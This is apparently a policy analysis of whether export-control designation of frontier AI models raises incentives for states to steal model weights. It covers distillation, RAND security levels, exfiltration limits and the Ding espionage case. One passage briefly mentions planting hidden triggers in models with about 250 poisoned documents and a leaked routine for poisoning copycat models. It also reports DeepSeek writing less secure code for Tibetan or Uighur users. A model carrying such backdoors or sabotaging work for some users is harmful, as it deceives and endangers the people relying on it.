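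In April 2026, when the White House first raised distillation as a national concern, Kratsios warned that it let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such a model may be good enough at office work or programming to remove most of the reason to steal the original. It is a much worse substitute for the original when the developer hides or filters the abilities someone wants, and those abilities are the most likely to interest an intelligence service.

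### The public record of weights theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment backed by many governments, found no confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. Ten months later, Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reported few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights.

In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public file-sharing network while Meta was offering them only to approved researchers. In early 2024, an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model. Nobody has publicly tied either leak to a state. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, which suggests that export controls on weights could make theft harder by limiting the number of copies, even if they also make it more attractive.

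In April 2026, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) published letters to nine technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The letters asked how the companies detect Chinese espionage, how they manage insider risk and whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. They also asked whether the companies had a policy of reporting security threats to the government, which suggests that senators could not assume they did.

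In October, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, sent a more specific request to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their weights, and for details of their defences. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click if it stole an advanced model. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none appears to have published an answer since.

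This thin record is weak evidence that nobody has stolen frontier weights. A developer may never notice that someone has copied its file, and one that does notice has reason to keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. An intelligence service that succeeded would want to keep using the model in secret.

The same record does not support the claim that American restrictions have increased theft. Testing that claim would require knowing how many attempts developers detected before and after January 2025, when BIS created the weights control, and before and after the June 2026 order. Dated answers to Khanna's letters would be the best evidence yet, although better detection could also make attempts appear more frequent.

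### Where each control pushes demand

Graylin and Rosenwasser, two critics of American policy, argue that controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The distillation campaigns give their argument some support, since Chinese companies gained access to Claude in large numbers even though Anthropic bans them. McGuire would reply that Washington has not really tried. He complains that the Trump administration constantly talks about beating China in AI but has done nothing with export controls, the tool that could slow China down.

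A control that doesn't stop the spread can also be useful if it delays a rival by enough. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek released its V4 model significantly late because it first tried and failed to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. It was able to go back to Nvidia chips partly because Chinese companies have older ones and partly because some chips get past the export restrictions. The chip controls therefore didn't prevent V4, but they apparently delayed it. Nobody has shown that a control on models caused a comparable delay.

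Different controls would lead a determined buyer to take different routes to a model. A control on the weights alone pushes a company in Mumbai towards buying access, and the company has little reason to steal the weights unless it needs to run the model privately or modify it.

McGuire's ban on Chinese-owned customers would close the Singapore route. Some of those customers would probably then turn to Chinese models and others to resellers. The Atlantic Council expects this kind of evasion because commercial spyware vendors set up subsidiaries elsewhere when a country tightened its export controls, as the Israeli company QuaDream did to reach European buyers. The Council therefore favors regulating resellers and requiring companies to disclose their real owners, instead of adding names to a list one at a time.

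An order barring all foreign users, like the one in June, sends lawful customers to competing models but would not by itself stop people who already pretend to be American. People with false accounts lost access to Fable that month only because Anthropic shut it off for everyone. A developer that could verify nationality would have kept serving Americans and any foreigners with convincing false American identities.

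Chip controls make distillation more attractive because a company short of computing power gains more from training on answers produced with someone else's chips. Tighter defences against distillation push companies towards domestic research if they can reproduce the ability themselves, and otherwise towards theft through insiders or intrusion.

The incentive to steal weights is strongest when a developer or government withholds a model from almost everyone. Resellers cannot sell access they do not have, and there may not yet be an open-weight model with the same ability. A state that wanted Mythos in the spring of 2026 could wait for its own companies to catch up, misuse a trusted partner's access, recruit an insider, or break in and copy the weights.

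## What stolen weights are worth to a rival state

Designating a model does not change its weights or what it can do. If designation makes the weights more valuable, it must do so by changing circumstances outside the file or by giving rivals new information. A rival state might want the weights to run the model, to learn what it can do and prepare defences, to train its own models, or to end the advantage the owner gets from being the only one to have it.

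### Lohn's account of China's motives

Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 April 2026 that until recently China had limited motives for stealing AI. He did not say why, but his description of the two countries' aims suggests that China could manage without the very best model. American companies were trying to build the most capable systems, whatever it took, in the hope of reaching artificial general intelligence that could replace much of the workforce and improve itself. China was trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that were good enough for many jobs. Even large American companies had adopted these models because they could run them on their own servers.

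Kyle Chan, who testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP the same month, also thought that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI to improve manufacturing, healthcare and other sectors, and were not pursuing artificial general intelligence. But he added that China's military and security agencies had long wanted AI for attack and defence. Those agencies are more likely than an industry ministry to steal model weights.

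Lohn thought the motives were growing because the best models had started to give users a tactical advantage, above all in hacking. In 2025 the company XBow found more flaws than any human to top a leaderboard for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws in their software. Anthropic's Mythos followed, but only a small group could test it. If China wanted to know what Mythos could do, Lohn said, "they have to steal it". He added that the companies with such models had a backlog of thousands of newly discovered flaws. A spy who copied that list could use it to break into other people's computers without needing the weights or any chips.

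Lohn's point about testing is a little too strong. A state could recruit someone at one of Anthropic's partners, misuse a partner's account, or study which flaws software companies suddenly started to fix. Anthropic also weakened the point by releasing Fable, the filtered public version, but outsiders still could not measure the hacking ability that would most interest an intelligence service.

Lohn called China's incentives mixed because Beijing often turns down American technology it could have. Washington had loosened its chip controls, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the Senate in April that China had not yet bought any of the chips on offer. Lohn concluded that the Communist Party preferred to build up domestic suppliers, even if this caused shortages in the meantime.

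He also thought Chinese officials feared hidden behaviour in foreign models. They had evidence of such behaviour in a Chinese model, because the security company CrowdStrike had reported that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. American studies had found that 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. Code that leaked from Anthropic that spring included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. A thief could not easily rule out something similar in a stolen file. This would matter a great deal to a ministry that wanted to use the model in government offices, but much less to a hacking team, which quickly finds out whether an attack works.

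Despite these reservations, Lohn was certain that China was acquiring American AI. His examples were recruiting researchers, smuggling chips and distilling models, none of which involves stealing weights.

### What a thief could do with the file

The published hardware requirements for Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggest what a thief would need to run a stolen model. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 12 Nvidia H200 chips before the model answered any requests. Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more chips for serving it. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300s, and several such groups for heavy traffic. Leading American developers do not publish the size of their closed models, so a stolen one could need more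 chips or fewer.

A state could easily find a few hundred chips for an intelligence agency. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI this year, according to 80,000 Hours. Offering a stolen model to the whole country would be much harder, since the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies also rent many of their best chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. Loading stolen weights onto those machines would risk exposing the theft to the operators.

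For hacking, a stolen American model would be much better than anything China could download in July 2026, when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed K3. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 was tested on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and never got as far as running code of its choice on the target. The most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. K3 also completed an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

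The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results are closer to what a thief would get than to what a customer gets. CAISI, the American institute, cautions that its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Given Fable's filters, that would fit the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable.

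The same ability is useful for defence. Writing about countries with no frontier developer of their own, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. China was in a similar position with Mythos. Anthropic had reported that a preview version found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser, many of which Chinese banks and ministries presumably use. With the weights, Chinese engineers could find and fix flaws in their own systems. But China would also benefit without stealing anything, because software companies usually send fixes to customers everywhere. Most successful intrusions still exploit old weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software, which a state can fix without a frontier model.

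A thief could also use the weights to train other models. LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains that someone who distils a closed model, by training another model on its answers, sees only those answers. Someone with the weights can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, collect as many answers as their chips can generate, and train the model further.

Stolen weights would help China less than it seems, because Chinese companies already learn so much through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that China would be about 13 months behind if computing power were all that mattered. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

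Finally, a rival may want to end the owner's exclusive advantage. Lohn thought theft could undermine American companies in world markets as well as help Chinese ones. But free Chinese models already undercut American prices without any theft. Exclusivity matters more in security than in commerce. If American agencies used a model to find flaws in Chinese networks, China could use a stolen copy to find the same flaws and fix them.

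Designation could raise the value of stolen weights when the model finds software flaws. If every bank and ministry in the world can use the model, they will repair much of what it finds, and a spy with the same model will have fewer weaknesses to exploit. If a government reserves the model for American organisations, systems in Delhi and Jakarta stay unrepaired for longer, and a stolen copy works against more targets. The June 2026 order could have had this effect if it had lasted longer than 18 days. A developer causes the same problem when it limits a model to a few partners.

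### What an intelligence service learns from a designation

Developers publish benchmark results, system cards (reports on a new model's abilities and risks) and announcements that rarely understate what the model can do. A designation reveals a model's value only if it adds information that developers have not already published.

The 2025 control added almost nothing to the incentive to steal model weights. BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so a foreign official could conclude that any model above that line was worth taking, but intelligence services could already work out for themselves that the best closed models were better than the open ones.

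The letters to Anthropic were more informative because they named two models. Still, as Hoefer noted at the time, outsiders knew the reasons for the order mostly second-hand. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak mattered little, a foreign intelligence service that took the order as proof that Fable had a unique ability would have overestimated the model.

A rival would learn more from the NSA's assessment of a model under the June executive order than from public benchmarks, because the agency's staff know about systems and weaknesses that those benchmarks don't cover. If a leak from these secret reviews revealed that the NSA considered one model far more dangerous than its system card suggested, a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to make stealing that model's weights a higher priority.

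American officials faced this problem during the Cold War. According to the news report *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*, the Pentagon's 1984 list of militarily critical technologies left out cryptography and nuclear power, although it still controlled both. The Pentagon also withheld the military reason for listing each item. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the Soviet Union bought uncontrolled technology legally and used its intelligence services to seek technology that was classified or under export control. Soviet planners may have used American controls to work out which technologies were valuable. They may equally have known what they wanted already and stolen what they could not buy.

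Secrecy can signal that a model is valuable even without a designation. For example, on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

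Any intelligence service that reads the statement now knows that two American companies hold models able to find such weaknesses. It also knows that the problem lies in the underlying mathematics and that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected, which narrows the search. It could not have learned as much from a benchmark score. The weights would be useful for finding further weaknesses, but a written description of an attack may be more attractive to steal. It could run to a few pages, and a spy could use it without any chips to run the model.

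The companies could hardly have stayed silent, because owners of vulnerable systems need time to replace their cryptography. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, citing Axios, describes the difficulty of warning the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI. The announcement may encourage honest research as much as theft, because people have more reason to search once they know there is something to find. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones.

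The discovery will also lose value as systems move to the newer standards. Both companies plan to move their own in the first half of 2027. A spy who obtained the method after most of the internet had switched could do little with new traffic, but might still be able to read messages recorded earlier if the weaknesses affect encryption.

### How quickly the weights lose value

In July 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell only because other companies had released better models. A stolen model falls behind in the same way, including when developers in the thief's own country release better ones.

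How long a stolen American model would stay ahead of Chinese ones depends on the gap between them, and estimates of that gap vary. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months between two Chinese open-weight models and the closed frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The AI engineer Sebastian Raschka found that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a Claude model released only 64 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).

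Estimates of the gap differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Sources also disagree about the trend. CAISI believed in May that the gap was widening, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited an independent index on which it had stayed about the same. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

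Epoch AI's index of model ability shows the frontier rising by about 14 points a year, so a six-month lead equals about 7 points. Suppose an American developer releases a model that scores 160 when the best Chinese model scores 153, and Chinese models are improving at the same rate. Suppose also that spies need two months to copy the weights and engineers need another month to get the model running.

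| Months after release | Stolen model | Best Chinese model | Advantage from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 153 | 7 |
| 3 (stolen model starts running) | 160 | 156.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 9 | 160 | 163.5 | −3.5 |

The thief gets three months of use, and the advantage shrinks throughout. Summed over those months, the advantage is 5.25 point-months, compared with 21 for someone who had the model from the day of release. A delay equal to half the lead therefore removes three-quarters of the value. If the lead were nine months instead of six, the same theft would give six months of use and 21 point-months. A policy that widens the American lead by half could make a successful theft four times as valuable, whatever the legal status of the weights.

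The example assumes that the spies steal a model that is already on sale. If they copied it while the developer was still testing it and had it running on the day of release, they would get the full six months. The example also treats ability as a single number. A stolen model that has fallen behind on average may still be the best available at one task, and what it produced while it was ahead can remain useful afterwards. If it finds a flaw in a common router in month four, the flaw stays useful until someone repairs it.

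For ordinary work, falling prices further shorten the useful life of stolen weights. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that performance comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. The price has therefore halved roughly every six months. A state that keeps running the same large stolen model soon pays more for each answer than one that has downloaded a newer model of the same ability.

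### Why the victim's loss is a poor measure of the thief's gain

The victim of a theft can lose far more than the thief gains. Warnings about theft often describe the victim's losses, such as the cost of training or a national lead. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly disclosed cases of economic espionage against mostly American companies between 1995 and 2024, and attributes about four-fifths of them to China.

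The two economists compared the victims with other companies in the same industry. When the spies succeeded, the victim's revenue fell by about 40 per cent within five years, and its research and development spending fell by a similar amount, though more gradually. They found no such fall when the attempt failed, which suggests that the theft caused the damage. The difference between successful and failed attempts is statistically clear for revenue but not for research spending.

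American exports in the targeted industries fell by about 40 per cent over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no matching rise in Chinese exports, which suggests that the thieves did not simply take over their victims' business. World exports in those industries fell by about 10 per cent, so some of the American loss seems to have benefited nobody. Chinese exports grew in industries where the spying had failed, so stolen secrets cannot explain that growth.

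Export figures miss some of what a thief gains. A Chinese company might use a stolen design to replace imports at home, as Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge, and a better weapon might never appear in trade statistics. Military motives seem likely in many of their cases, since 88 per cent of the targeted industries made goods with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47 per cent of all industries. The study also covers only detected and disclosed thefts. Thieves do sometimes gain, and the economists cite research that East Germany used espionage to keep pace with West German industry.

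Losses were largest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli favor the explanation that a stolen secret matters less where technology soon becomes obsolete, though they accept that companies in slower industries may instead have thinner profits to absorb the shock. Frontier AI is one of the fastest-moving industries, so if their explanation is right, a developer whose weights were stolen might recover faster than most of the victims in the study, provided it could keep releasing better models.

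The thief's gain can also exceed the developer's loss. A state that copied Mythos and used it only to break into foreign networks might gain a great deal while Anthropic lost no customers and noticed nothing.

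## Whether designation makes theft harder or costlier

A government that cuts off a rival's lawful access to a model could still keep theft unattractive by making it more likely to fail or punishing it more heavily. In the earlier example, theft became worthwhile at about a 14 per cent chance of success once the state lost lawful access, down from 25 per cent.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for how well model weights are protected comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

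| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
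| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies, of a kind they can run over 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while chips are using them |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

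RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, so that one mistake does not expose the weights. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The limit on outgoing data relies on the size of the weights. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to send out, which gives guards time to notice. A service that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would stay within that limit because it sends out only 0.4 megabytes a second. But a service a hundred times as busy would need 40 megabytes a second, and a thief who took over all of that capacity could remove the file in about seven hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work without harming legitimate use. The answer may depend largely on how many customers share a connection.

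The experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development.

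RAND also warns against judging the cost of an attack by the price of its tools. A flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can use it on several targets. Each use risks exposing the flaw, but one more theft may still cost much less than a defender expects.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

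A developer slightly below SL3 may be unable to stop its own employees from stealing weights, and even one fully at SL3 should not expect to stop a leading intelligence agency. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the level required. This admission is better evidence than the anonymous ratings because Anthropic had commercial reasons not to make it.

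Anthropic told the Financial Times that defence against state-backed attackers needed more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to Proto Thema. Ynet notes that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

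Anthropic had already slowed down to improve its security. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he explained that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He added that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is not good enough, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

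Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment and related work, and is now moving more than 100 others.

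Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese developers. Anthropic may be more worried about its American competitors, who Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). But investors did not seem alarmed. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, though his essay covered much besides the delay.

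OpenAI had tightened its security by July 2025. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes fingerprint scanners on some rooms, isolated computers for much of the company's technology, and a rule that nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval. OpenAI also restricted discussion of new projects. During development of its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, staff on the project had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared office.

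People at OpenAI did not attribute these changes to the export control of January 2025. The work had begun the year before and sped up after DeepSeek released a competing model, which OpenAI accused it of building by distilling OpenAI's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Anthropic delayed its training in the same month that BIS removed the weights control. Both companies therefore improved their security without a designation requiring it, although neither has reached a level meant to stop a state. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

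### What different requirements would add and cost

| Measure | Effect on theft | Money | Speed | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement alone | May reduce copies abroad, does not protect those at home | Lost foreign sales | Little effect on research | Some foreign staff may need licences |
| Mandatory security standards | Potentially large if inspectors check compliance | High | Slower research and releases | Fewer people can work with the weights |
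| Government threat intelligence | Helps developers that act on it | Low | Little delay | Some staff need clearances |
| Staff vetting | Finds some insiders before they get access | Moderate | Slower hiring | Puts off some candidates |
| Limits on foreign employees | Removes a few possible thieves and many harmless colleagues | Cost of replacing staff | Can halt projects | Very high |

Mandatory security standards are the most direct way to lower a thief's chance of success. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a standard strong enough to stop the leading state groups in the SL4 row, with technical and financial help from the US government. The standard would cover models that a developer uses only internally, which most existing forms of designation do not affect. Anthropic has itself proposed federal rules that include security requirements for weights, according to The Decoder's *Dario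 Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

A standard could also keep a company from losing customers to American rivals that take fewer precautions. If Anthropic delays its next model by six weeks to improve security and OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic pays for the security and also loses customers to OpenAI. A rule that delayed both equally would leave their positions relative to each other roughly unchanged, though Chinese developers would gain on both.

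Some of the cost of securing model weights is in refitting data centres. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, found in April 2025 that the leading AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage, and that those under construction probably were too. One of its founders, Edouard Harris, warned that dozens of sites might become "stranded assets" because their owners could not refit them to the necessary standard. TIME's *Exclusive Report* also includes Gladstone's account of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. Neither the company nor the stolen material has been publicly identified.

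RAND warns that a very prescriptive security framework may divert an organisation's attention from its real weaknesses to a fixed list. A company could pass an inspection of its passwords and networks while a contractor kept an unguarded copy of the weights. RAND therefore offers its levels as guidance, not as a compliance regime, and Congress would need to add some test of whether the defences work. One such test, already on RAND's list, is to have the company's testers try repeatedly to steal the weights.

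Threat intelligence is inexpensive, and it is useful because public information about state attacks is so poor. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the sophisticated state operations they knew about had never become public. A company that studies only published cases will therefore underestimate the threat. The agencies could correct this by warning companies, but they might have to reveal how they learned of an attack, and a warning helps only if the company has the staff and the will to act on it. The need for such warnings is probably growing. Chinese cyber activity rose by 150 per cent in 2024, according to a finding by the security company CrowdStrike cited in The Cipher Brief.

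Staff vetting and limits on foreign employees address insiders, whom RAND's experts generally agreed were a significant source of risk. The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked as an engineer at Google, shows how easily both measures can miss an insider. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Google hired him in 2019, he became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, and he began copying confidential files in May 2022. The deemed-export rule did not apply to him by then because he was a permanent resident. A background check when he joined would probably have found nothing either, since he began copying files three years later, around the time a Chinese company was trying to recruit him.

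Restricting access for everyone is a better defence than sorting staff by nationality. Some of RAND's experts believed that a developer could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A good interface eases the conflict between security and research by letting researchers run experiments on the weights without being able to copy them.

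Limits on foreign employees could help a rival. An engineer who loses her job in San Francisco because of them still remembers how her team trained its last model. A laboratory in Beijing or Paris may hire her and gain some of that knowledge, even if the limits protect the weights. Babel's article also mentions concern about growing xenophobia in American technology companies, which employ many skilled people of Asian origin. If a company treats these employees as suspects, fewer of them may report a colleague's odd behaviour.

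### Whether government help adds places to attack

More government involvement could give more people access to the weights, in more buildings. This is a serious objection because governments lose secrets too. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It also lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way attackers get around good defences.

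Contractors are also a risk. Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, sold software exploits to the Russian broker Operation Zero, although his employer reportedly intended them only for the United States and some of its allies. The case appears in The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.

Suppose a thief has a 0.3 chance of stealing the weights from the developer, and government help lowers this to 0.2. If the government also keeps a copy, which the thief has an independent 0.1 chance of stealing, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 0.28. The second copy cancels most of the improvement. In the earlier example, theft was worthwhile above a 0.25 chance of success, so government help would deter the state only if the government did not keep a copy.

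The government can give developers most of the help they need without holding a copy of the weights. Officials can share warnings, advise on the design of a data centre, or try to break into it as a test. They can also examine the model on the developer's computers, through the same restricted interface that its researchers use. The objection is much stronger against moving the weights to a national laboratory or installing them in several agencies. Moving them might still be worthwhile if the government site were far better protected and the developer deleted its own copies, but a company that sells access to its model cannot delete them.

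### Export crimes and theft

Export law and theft law punish different conduct. Under ECRA, companies can face civil penalties, and an individual who wilfully breaks the export rules can face up to 20 years in prison.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes the theft of trade secrets, whether or not they are on a control list. Closed model weights would normally qualify as a trade secret if their developer takes reasonable steps to protect them. Ordinary trade secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine for each count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and $5 million, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

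Ding's case tested the second offence. Over nearly a year he uploaded confidential Google files to his personal cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving the company, he downloaded them to his own computer. The jury found that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). He was not charged with taking any model's weights. The files were closer to training knowledge, since they would have helped someone build the machines companies use to train models.

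Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Zhisuan claimed in a document that it had experience with Google's platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

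In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage verdicts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit when he took the files. The ruling, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, limited the question to the period from May 2022 to April 2023. Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, one of the clearest links to the state, came only in late 2023.

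The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, well above the standard range of zero to six months. He also imposed two years of supervised release and ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

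An export listing could make some insiders easier to convict, because an export charge does not require proof that they meant to help a foreign government. But prosecutors would have to prove that the insider knowingly exported the controlled item or released it to a foreign person without permission. Copying files to a private account in the United States might not be enough. The removal of ECCN 4E091 has also made export charges harder to bring for the theft of weights.

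American prosecutors could reach Ding because he lived in California, worked for a company that cooperated with investigators, and left records in its systems. An intelligence officer who copies weights while working from an office in Beijing leaves fewer identifiable traces, and China will not extradite him. Prosecutors can still charge him, which may stop him from travelling to some countries, but he can keep his job and the Chinese state keeps the stolen weights.

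When a state recruits an insider to steal model weights, the insider is the one who risks prison. Heavier sentences might still make recruitment more expensive, since an employee with more to lose may demand more money or refuse. If a year in prison is typical, the sentence may do little to deter a well-paid engineer who has a lucrative offer, although the engineer would also lose their career in the United States.

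### Sanctions on companies that benefit

Sanctions can reach people and companies that American courts cannot. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. The government first used the law in February 2026, against Operation Zero and its network. Like the Economic Espionage Act, the law applies whether or not the stolen material was under export control.

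The second use came on 19 October 2026, when the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that one of the four, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, had given Zhisuan early funding in return for a stake, and that the other three had links to MiraclePlus. Sanctioning the investor was probably more useful than sanctioning Zhisuan, because a small start-up can close and reopen under another name, while an investor with stakes in many companies has a reason to ask where the next founder got his technology.

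None of the six developers that American agencies accuse of distillation was among the five. Distillation also may not count as theft of trade secrets under the 2022 law, since the distiller collects answers that the developer sends to its customers. Stealing weights would fit the law much better.

China rejected the October sanctions. A week later, its commerce ministry responded with draft rules that would let it bar foreign companies from investing or trading in China if it found that they had stolen Chinese trade secrets and endangered national interests. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that many of the proposed measures resemble powers China already has. An American company with a large business in China might therefore prefer its government not to punish a theft too publicly.

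BIS can also punish a company that benefits from theft by adding it to the Entity List. Exporters then need a licence to send the company most American goods and technology, and BIS usually refuses. BIS listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 for supporting the modernisation of China's military. American agencies accuse the company of distilling American models after it was listed. This case is a poor test of deterrence, because BIS listed the company for something else, and a company already on the list has less to lose by breaking another rule.

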